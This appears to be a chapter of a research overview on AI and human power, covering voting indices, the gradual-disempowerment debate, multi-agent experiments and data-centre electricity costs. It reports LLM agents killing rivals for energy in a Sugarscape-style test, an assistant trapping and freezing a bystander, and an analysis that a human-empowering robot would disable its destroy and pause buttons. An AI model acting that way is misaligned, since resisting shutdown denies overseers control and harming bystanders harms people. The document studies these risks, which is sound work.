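The council then admits an AI bloc with two votes, and a proposal now needs three votes out of five. The four blocs can line up in 24 orders. If the AI bloc comes first, its two votes are not enough, and if it comes last, the human blocs have already supplied the three votes needed. It is pivotal when it comes second or third, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. The AI bloc therefore has an index of 1/2 with only 40 percent of the votes, and each human bloc has an index of 1/6. The table shows what happens if the AI bloc has fewer or more votes.

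| AI bloc's votes | Votes needed | AI bloc's index | Each human bloc's index | Can the human blocs outvote it together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 3/4 | 1/12 | No |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 | 0 | No |

With three votes, the AI bloc cannot pass a motion alone, but it can block any motion, including one to expel it. With four votes, the human blocs keep their seats and votes but can never change a result.

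The method makes power look constant-sum in these figures. Exactly one member is pivotal in each order, so the indices always add up to 1, and a new member can gain power only if others lose some. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) distinguish a voter's influence over decisions from a voter's expected share of a fixed prize, such as the cabinet posts that a winning coalition divides. In *Voting power measurement* (2005), they argue that earlier researchers confused the two, treating influence as a share of a constant total.

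The Penrose-Banzhaf index has no fixed total across voters. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes it as the probability that a voter will be decisive if everyone else is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of one another. With three human blocs and majority rule, each bloc is decisive when the other two disagree, so each has an index of 1/2 and the total is 1.5. Under a unanimity rule, each bloc would be decisive only when the other two both voted yes, so each would have an index of 1/4 and the total would be 0.75. A change of rules can therefore reduce everyone's influence at once.

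By this measure, too, each human bloc loses half of its influence when the AI bloc joins with two votes, falling from 1/2 to 1/4, while the AI bloc has 3/4. The human blocs' loss is therefore not just a side effect of using an index whose values must add up to 1.

Losing influence does not always mean losing votes, however. Under the same assumptions, Napel shows that a voter's chance of being on the winning side is 1/2 plus half of the Penrose-Banzhaf index. For each human bloc, this chance falls from 75 percent to 62.5 percent. But an AI bloc might not vote independently of people:

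| How the AI bloc votes | Chance that human bloc A gets its way | Chance for each of blocs B and C |
|---|---|---|
| There is no AI bloc | 75% | 75% |
| Independently of people | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With the majority of human blocs | 75% | 75% |
| Always with bloc A | 100% | 50% |

As long as an AI bloc follows the human majority, it doesn't turn any decision against that majority. If it obeys bloc A instead, A becomes a dictator, and the votes of B and C have no effect on the outcome.

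Both indices describe only the formal rules. Napel points out that rhetorical skill and friendships can matter more than the rules in an actual decision. An AI adviser without a vote would score zero on both indices even if it wrote every member's speeches.

### A higher income and a smaller share

People can become wealthier even as their share of wealth shrinks. Suppose people receive 60 percent of the island's output and AI-run firms receive the rest. If output then grows tenfold and people's share falls to 10 percent, they still receive more than before.

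| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| People's income | 60 | 100 |
| AI-run firms' income | 40 | 900 |
| People's share of control over spending | 60% | 10% |

People's income rises by two-thirds, while the share of spending they control falls by five-sixths. If prices stay the same, they can buy more boats and medicine than before. But suppose people and the firms campaign on opposite sides of a proposed law. Each side spends a tenth of its income, and its chance of winning equals its share of campaign spending. People's campaign budget rises from 6 to 10, but their chance of winning falls from 60 percent to 10 percent.

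Money rarely buys laws this directly. Voters may ignore the advertisements, and parliament could limit campaign spending. So how much political power people lose as their share of income falls depends on their institutions, and on whether those institutions keep serving people as AI systems take over more of the work.

### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a less visible reason matters more: none of these systems can run without human work and thought. As AI replaces both, the paper argues, people could gradually lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to gain power.

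People produce most goods and services for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour. Farmers, sailors and baristas supply a shopper's coffee because they earn money by doing so, and she has money to buy it because her own work is useful to somebody. If AI systems did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

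States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, which has given rulers reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Automated guards might never refuse, and AI surveillance could detect a revolt before it began. Kulveit and colleagues, including Duvenaud, compare a government with such tools to a *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar income and depends less on its citizens.

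Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little harm. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, these became training material for later models, and other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

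People would hand over this work because each had a good reason to. A firm that waits for a manager to approve every decision loses customers to one that doesn't. Governments fear that rival states will automate first. Students stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to buy machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar cycle, in which faster AI-run operations require more AI to keep pace, until nobody can remove the AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse.

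### How one loss leads to another

Parliaments regulate firms, and voters can replace parliaments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections, which might be expected to keep institutions in check, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI-run firms replace most of the island's workers, and parliament taxes the firms to pay everyone an income. People live well, but they now depend on parliament for their income, while parliament gets nearly all its revenue from a few firms. If parliament postpones an election, citizens can't pressure it by striking or withholding taxes, and it can threaten to stop their payments.

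The 2026 position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but most Saudi and Omani citizens are well off by world standards. These two countries suggest that a state can provide for people who have little say in how it governs them.

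Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome *relative disempowerment*. In their version, people may be rich while most of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. *Absolute disempowerment* would leave people struggling to meet basic needs if, for instance, AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Their argument for a loss of influence is stronger than their argument for this further step, because institutions that no longer need people may still protect them because of habit, law or concern.

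### Would people still own the machines?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some of them would still own the machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent. Human owners would also remain the main customers for culture, so AI systems would have to produce what those owners wanted.

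Davidson expects power to end up with a few owners and officials rather than with AI systems. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than a future in which developers solve alignment and all of humanity still loses power.

Kulveit replied that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights, so human ownership makes people more dependent on the state. He also pointed out that people don't necessarily control income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another defender of the paper added that ordinary investors might not own shares in the firms that grew fastest. In 2025, for example, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic.

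Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about who controls a state. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit expects a ministry's AI systems to serve the ministry rather than the minister, who may already serve the ministry more than control it. Davidson asks why the minister would not notice and change the systems' goals.

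Blocs B and C lose their influence whether the AI bloc obeys bloc A or votes for its own purposes, so the two outcomes would feel much the same to most islanders. But AI systems gain power at humanity's expense only if the AI bloc votes for its own purposes. If it obeys bloc A, a few people have used AI to take power from the rest, and solving alignment would not prevent that.

### Do AI systems have to work together?

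In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that one person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite against humanity either, since Chinese and American systems, for instance, are unlikely to cooperate much. He expects many human owners and lasting checks and balances.

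Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that the argument does not require AI systems to collude, disobey or be misaligned. He expects people to let AI systems act on their own because this works better, and those who insist on staying in charge to lose to those who don't. The problem, in his view, is that people will be unable to coordinate to stop this. Rivalry among AI systems would make a conspiracy harder, as Cowen says, but it would also put any firm or country that slowed down at a greater disadvantage.

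### Delegation that people can reverse

Handing decisions to AI does not always reduce people's influence. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI systems could give them more effective control over events than they would have alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot users, likewise does not treat deference to AI as disempowering in itself.

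*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. When the AI bloc on the council has two votes, the human blocs can still expel it if they all agree, but when it has three, they have no lawful way to do so.

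The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The islanders may have the legal right to take back the port, but that is of little use if nobody remembers how to run it. They could test whether they still can by running the port without AI for one week each year. If ships piled up outside the harbour, the islanders would know they had less control than the law gave them.

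Kulveit and colleagues suggest other warning signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how complex laws have become. They also propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries could gain by evading them. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Mowshowitz doubts that oversight would help much if the overseers could not understand the decisions and knew they might lose their jobs for slowing things down.

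Davidson is more hopeful because a gradual process gives people time to notice it and respond, with help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's means of correcting course would weaken at the same time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for all assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could fail if unemployed voters blocked new data centres, or if a failing government could no longer protect the centres. Progress would then slow before people had lost all their influence.

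### Is a smaller share a loss?

Barnett questions whether people should mind losing relative power. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution but did not necessarily become worse off, while most other people gained. He thinks people need not become worse off as AI systems gain influence either, and that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. He adds that retired people already live on what they own, and that the law protects individuals from a society that could easily overpower them.

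One reader asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitats. Another asked whether AI systems would eventually own everything if they invested better than people. Suppose people start with 90 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year on it, while AI systems start with 10 percent and earn 10 percent. If both reinvest everything, AI systems would own more than half after 48 years. After a century, people would be about 130 times richer than at the start but would own only 8 percent of the total. Davidson would reply that people could hire AI systems to invest for them and earn the same 10 percent.

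Whether those people have lost anything important depends partly on ethics. Kulveit and colleagues would call this situation an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own ends. Barnett would also count the AI systems' gains.

But people who care only about their standard of living still have a reason to want some influence, since their wealth would last only as long as the laws that protected it. They would not need a majority on every question. The island could let the AI bloc outvote people on shipping schedules but require two of the three human blocs to approve any change to property law, the courts or the basic income. The human blocs could then block these changes however many votes the AI bloc had, as long as the officials and machines enforcing the rule still obeyed it.

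## Experiments with artificial agents competing for resources

Economists can calculate when an agent would gain by taking from others, but real agents may not behave as calculated. Experimenters can put artificial agents in a small world, change the supply of some resource, and count how often the agents share or fight.

### Learning to fight over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and reported it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their game, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a fixed delay. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

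Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. The agents began with no strategy and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They learned to fire more when apples were scarce and when hits removed a rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack, because one agent could not pick them all.

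Suppose each agent can pick at most 50 apples in an hour. If 40 grow, two peaceful agents get 20 each, while an agent on its own gets 40. If 200 grow, each gets 50 whether or not the other is there, and an attack only wastes time. The 200 apples are plentiful because each agent has only one body. Any supply might be scarce for an AI system that could build more harvesters.

Far-sighted agents attacked more than short-sighted ones, because removing a rival brings rewards only later. Harris and Suo's gridworlds showed a similar effect when one agent could trap the other. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more in Gathering, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. But in a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves could get more reward by catching their prey together, and wolves with larger networks cooperated more. In these games, more capable agents were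 better at whichever behaviour was harder to learn, whether fighting or cooperating.

The agents in Gathering had few alternatives to fighting because they could not talk, agree to divide the apples or sell them to each other. Most of the settings that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, like the game in Salib and Goldstein's first table.

### A lake shared by language models

Language models can talk, so they have a chance to agree on limits. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of the same model share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three stages:

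1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. Five agents who start with a full lake can each take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times with each model.

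| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted all year | Average total per agent (120 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 20 to 24 |

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these failures to poor foresight. The agents were mostly not trying to win at one another's expense, since all five ended up with far less than they could have had. They shared better when a sentence added to their instructions asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. According to the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that sentence also told them how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Letting the agents talk also reduced overuse by 21 percent.

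Piatti and colleagues then gave one agent a different goal. Four copies of GPT-4o spent three months together before a newcomer joined, which was instructed to maximize its own profit and not to care about the others. The resource now lasted all year in only a third of runs. The average total catch per agent fell from 66 to 35, and catches became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

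The newcomer could overfish, but it could not drive the other four agents off the lake. If it could have, it might have taken the whole sustainable catch of 50 tons a month, or 600 tons a year, instead of the 120 it would get if all five shared equally. Good foresight protects the fish in either case, but it protects the other agents only if nobody can exclude them.

### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation of language model agents based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of a simple society. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and use energy with every step. They can look for more energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions describe these actions and state that agents without energy die, but they do not tell the agents to survive.

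When energy was available and up to 60 agents could live on the grid, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked at times, while GPT-4.1 mini mostly tried to reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami plot these behaviours over 1,000 steps but do not give an overall attack rate.

One experiment tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. An agent that stays still uses one unit per step, so each had about 20 steps to live, and killing the other could roughly double that. A second version added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

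| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in "game" | Shared in "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80 percent, and two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami write that attack rates exceeded 80 percent in the strongest models and that larger models were more aggressive, but the results differ more between companies than between larger and smaller models. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for their successors.

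The samples also seem small. Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six per model in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. A model that attacks 30 percent of the time would have a 12 percent chance of never attacking in six trials.

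We can't attribute the attacks to scarcity alone, because the two-agent test also removed most of the alternatives to attacking. A hungry agent in the larger simulation could walk to another energy source, but the experimenters provided none in the test. The total energy could therefore only fall, and one agent could gain energy only if the other lost it.

The agents may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. One agent told its victim before attacking: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Human writing contains many stories about desperate survivors, and the instructions mentioned death and killing. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly disappeared when the model was told it was playing a game. But since one sentence changed its behaviour so much, the model may instead have been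 following whichever story the instructions suggested. The difference would not matter to someone the agent attacked, but it matters for predicting attacks, because an agent that follows a story may attack when it has nothing to gain or stay peaceful when it has a lot to gain.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them. GPT-4o and three smaller models complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, although survival is a standard example of instrumental convergence. Survival conflicted with the task here, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that an agent must survive to complete.

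### An agent that tries to increase human power

Researchers have also built agents whose only aim is to give people more power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose such an objective for a robot that neither knows nor guesses what people want. The robot evaluates a situation in four steps:

1. For each person, and for each goal that person might have, it estimates the chance *V* that the person could achieve the goal. It allows for human mistakes, habits and social norms.
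2. It squares these chances and adds them up over all the goals. The sum, *X*, is roughly the number of outcomes the person can reliably choose between. Heitzig and Potham define the person's power as log₂ *X*.
3. It combines everyone's power into a single score, which is higher when 1/*X*, added up over all people, is smaller.
4. It adds up the scores over time, with less weight on the distant future, and usually chooses the action with the best total. It does not always do so, as a precaution against pushing an imperfect measure to extremes.

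Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an *X* of 2. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an *X* of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is no better than having no choice.

The third step determines how the robot treats inequality. The table uses a simplified score, minus the sum of 1/*X*, for an island with two people.

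| Islander A's *X* | Islander B's *X* | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | −1.001 |

The robot scores higher by leaving both islanders with two options than by giving B a thousand and A only one. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula so that no gain to someone who already has a choice can justify taking away another person's last choice. Total power is not fixed, so the robot can also improve its score by giving everyone more power.

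The objective was tested on a grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. With only one person on the grid, the robot never had to weigh one person's power against another's.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out mathematically what such a robot would do in other situations. It would usually divide resources equally between two people, and it would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But it might let people hold false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. It might also gain more power than the people it helped, for instance by doing research that only it could fully understand. People's *absolute power* would then rise while their *relative power* fell, which would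 be a success under the robot's objective.

The robot might even resist human control. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot cannot help anyone. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. Instrumental convergence therefore applies even to an agent whose only goal is to increase people's power.

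### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies an assistant that tries to increase one person's power while someone else is present. The paper measures that power as *empowerment*, which is higher the more a person's actions affect where that person ends up. If two people are in locked rooms and only one has a key, the one with the key has more empowerment.

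In Yang and colleagues' first grid, a simulated user starts in a corner behind some boxes, and a simulated bystander starts in a narrow hallway. Each scores by touching a key and then reaching a star. They can stand on the star at the same time, so both can succeed. The assistant learned to push a box out of the user's way, but left it where it trapped the bystander in the hallway. They point out that the assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving aside and leaving the box where it was.

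The bystander also lost power when the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and when it could move any box from a distance. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did this more and more during training. Its only objective was to increase the user's empowerment, and a bystander who cannot move is less likely to get in the user's way.

Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the star to make 110 versions of the first grid. The bystander lost power in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway. We can't infer from these figures how often such harm would happen elsewhere, because the walls and boxes stayed the same in every version, and they had designed the grid to have a bottleneck. In an open field, one person could move freely without confining another.

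Another assistant maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost power, this assistant increased the bystander's power in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user scored lower than before. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give still more weight to whoever had less power, but they tested it with only one person, so the test cannot show how much help the user would lose.

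The assistant in these experiments gained nothing for itself but increased one person's power at another's expense, like the AI bloc that always votes with bloc A on the island's council. A company that sold such assistants could truthfully say that every customer had gained power, while people who did not buy one had fewer and fewer options.

### The price of not depending on a teammate

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, let agents protect themselves against such losses. They define a teammate's power over an agent as the reward the agent would lose if the teammate turned against it for one step. With a single teammate, the agent maximizes

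task reward − λ × the teammate's power over the agent

at each step, where λ determines how much reward the agent will give up for safety.

In one example, an agent can choose a reward of 3 that its teammate can cut to 0, or a reward of 2 that its teammate can't change. The first option scores 3 − 3λ and the second scores 2, so the agent chooses the second if λ is above 1/3. The islanders face a similar choice if they can buy all their heart drugs from the AI-run firm or pay more to keep an old factory open. Suppose relying on the firm is worth 3 if it keeps delivering and 0 if it stops. If the chance that it will stop is *p*, relying on it is worth 3 − 3*p* on average. A λ of 1/3 therefore has the same effect as a one-in-three chance that the firm will stop deliveries.

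Li and Dennis prove a similar equivalence for games with many steps. They use it to show that these games always have an equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best trade-off between reward and safety given what the others do. They also trained agents in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Agents that used the penalty had less power over one another than agents trained only for reward, and they avoided disaster when one of them stopped cooperating.

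If every member of a team uses this penalty, power becomes less concentrated. But each agent limits only the power that others have over it, not its power over them. If an AI system used the penalty and people did not, it would have a reason to weaken people's ability to switch it off, because that ability is a form of power over its reward. To protect people, their institutions would have to apply the penalty and accept the higher prices it brings.

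### Stronger agents and the option to trade

The competitors in Gathering and GovSim had equal abilities, and the two agents in the Sugarscape-style scarcity test started with equal energy. The robots and assistants could do things that the simulated people could not, such as opening doors or moving boxes, but they had no goals of their own. The argument for catastrophe is about systems that have their own goals and are much stronger than people, and none of these experiments included such an agent.

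The experimenters also decided how scarce resources would be, so they could learn how agents respond to scarcity but not whether AI systems will face it. That depends on factors such as the cost of launching machines into space. None of the competing agents had money or enforceable contracts, which critics such as Barnett expect to make peace attractive. AI agents that buy and sell in real commerce have these more often, but they can rarely seize what they want.

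An experiment could test the dispute more directly by letting an agent either trade for a resource or try to seize it, and by varying the chance that an attack succeeds. If trade yields half of the resource, a successful attack yields all of it and a failed attack yields nothing, an agent that wants only the resource should attack when its chance of success is above 50 percent. If a model kept trading at 90 percent, it would seem to have scruples or to care about something besides the resource. If it attacked at 10 percent, it would be acting against its own interests, and better terms of trade might not stop it.

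## Observations of AI in use today

Outside the laboratory, AI systems already use large amounts of electricity, write software and run small shops. Almost everything researchers have measured so far is the effect of firms using AI, rather than of AI systems pursuing their own goals. If a data centre raises a family's electricity bill, for example, the extra money goes to people who own power stations. Researchers can therefore use these observations to test the economic mechanism, in which machines and people bid for the same things, but not whether AI systems would want to take power.

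### Electricity and memory chips

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the roughly 415 they used in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Data centres built mainly for AI increased their electricity use by 50 percent, although the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. More people are using AI, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

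The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. That is too little to cause a general shortage, but data centres cluster in a few places, and households there could pay more for electricity.

Whether a data centre raises households' electricity bills depends on how much supply is added. Suppose an island's wires cost $900,000 a year to maintain, however much electricity they carry, and a wind farm generates electricity for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Households use 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, and a new data centre uses another 5 million. If the wind farm can't meet the extra demand, the island has to run an old diesel generator at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The island's electricity market pays every generator the price of the most expensive one running.

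| Cents per kilowatt-hour | Wires | Power | Household price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Data centre, with enough wind power | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Data centre, with diesel setting the price | 6 | 12 | 18 |

In the second row everybody gains, because the data centre helps to pay for the wires. In the third row, households pay $400,000 a year more than before, and the wind farm's owner earns an extra $700,000 for the same electricity. This transfer would end if the high price led somebody to build a second wind farm.

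The United States as a whole has looked more like the second row. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill*, estimate that each doubling of a state's data-centre capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered household electricity prices by about 3.5 percent. All three work at EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Companies may build data centres where electricity is already cheap, which would make the centres seem to lower prices more than they do. To correct for this, they used a highway plan from 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which mostly follow the highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres. The plan should otherwise have little effect on electricity prices today, except through population and economic activity, which they adjusted for.

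Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that growing electricity demand tends to go with lower rates, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. They attribute much of the recent rise in bills to ageing wires and extreme weather. But *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, notes that the laboratory's finding on demand did not hold in the region served by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States.

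PJM looks more like the third row. Monitoring Analytics (2026), which monitors PJM's markets independently, found that wholesale power cost 50.3 percent more per unit in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although use rose only 2.5 percent. About three-fifths of the increase came from the cost of energy itself, which also depends on fuel prices and the weather. Another third came from capacity payments, which PJM makes to power stations for promising to be available in a future year, and which roughly tripled. Monitoring Analytics attributes part of the cost of these payments to data centres. Utility Dive (2026) puts that part at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale price from January to July. This excludes any effect data centres had on energy or transmission prices.

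Much of this money pays for capacity to serve data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 capacity auction to data centres, including $6.2 billion to forecasts of new ones. It also reported that data centres added $29.4 billion to capacity charges over the last four auctions, or 46 percent of the total.

PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power stations, but *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that obstacles outside the market are keeping new supply from arriving fast enough. Until it does, existing power stations earn more for the capacity they already had, and their customers pay for it.

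Texas may face a similar choice. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data-centre projects they had announced in the state, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents. These are modelled results, and companies often announce projects they never build.

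The national estimate and the PJM figures are compatible. Watten and colleagues studied a period when data centres were smaller, and they warn that their result could weaken or reverse if shortages of turbines and transformers make new supply expensive. The IEA reports that gas turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

AI companies also compete with one another for chips. The IEA expects the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. The shortage alone doesn't show whether other people gain or lose. They would lose if manufacturers made less memory for phones and laptops in order to make more for AI, and would gain later if high prices funded new factories.

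People can still refuse to host the data centres that AI runs on. Roughly 70 percent of Americans say they oppose data centres near where they live, according to a Gallup poll that Watten and colleagues cite, and local opposition has grown.

### More code, but few more releases

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their work is a good place to look for gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) counted commits, or saved changes to a program, by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that finish a line of code raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

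Much less of this reached users. Developers with AI tools started 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. A simple formula with that elasticity, which gives both inputs equal weight, is

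output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human work and AI's contribution both start at 1 and AI's rises to 2.8, output grows by 24 percent. Even unlimited AI would raise output by only 26 percent, because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works. Those people keep their bargaining power as long as AI can't do that work.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. They found somewhat more new apps, but no increase in total app use. If total use stays the same, a new app can gain users only when other apps lose them. The new app's developer may then gain mostly at a rival's expense, although users would still benefit if the new apps were better.

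Estimates of the benefit to programmers vary. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that put the productivity gain at 3.6 percent by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers became more productive, even though beginners used AI for a larger share of their code.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the effect more directly by comparing tasks that developers did with and without AI. But more and more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks its data understate the gain. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part.

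The refusals are good evidence that developers value these tools. They could also be an early sign of dependence, like that of the patients who buy all their heart drugs from one AI-run firm. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how well these developers could still work if the tools disappeared or became ten times as expensive.

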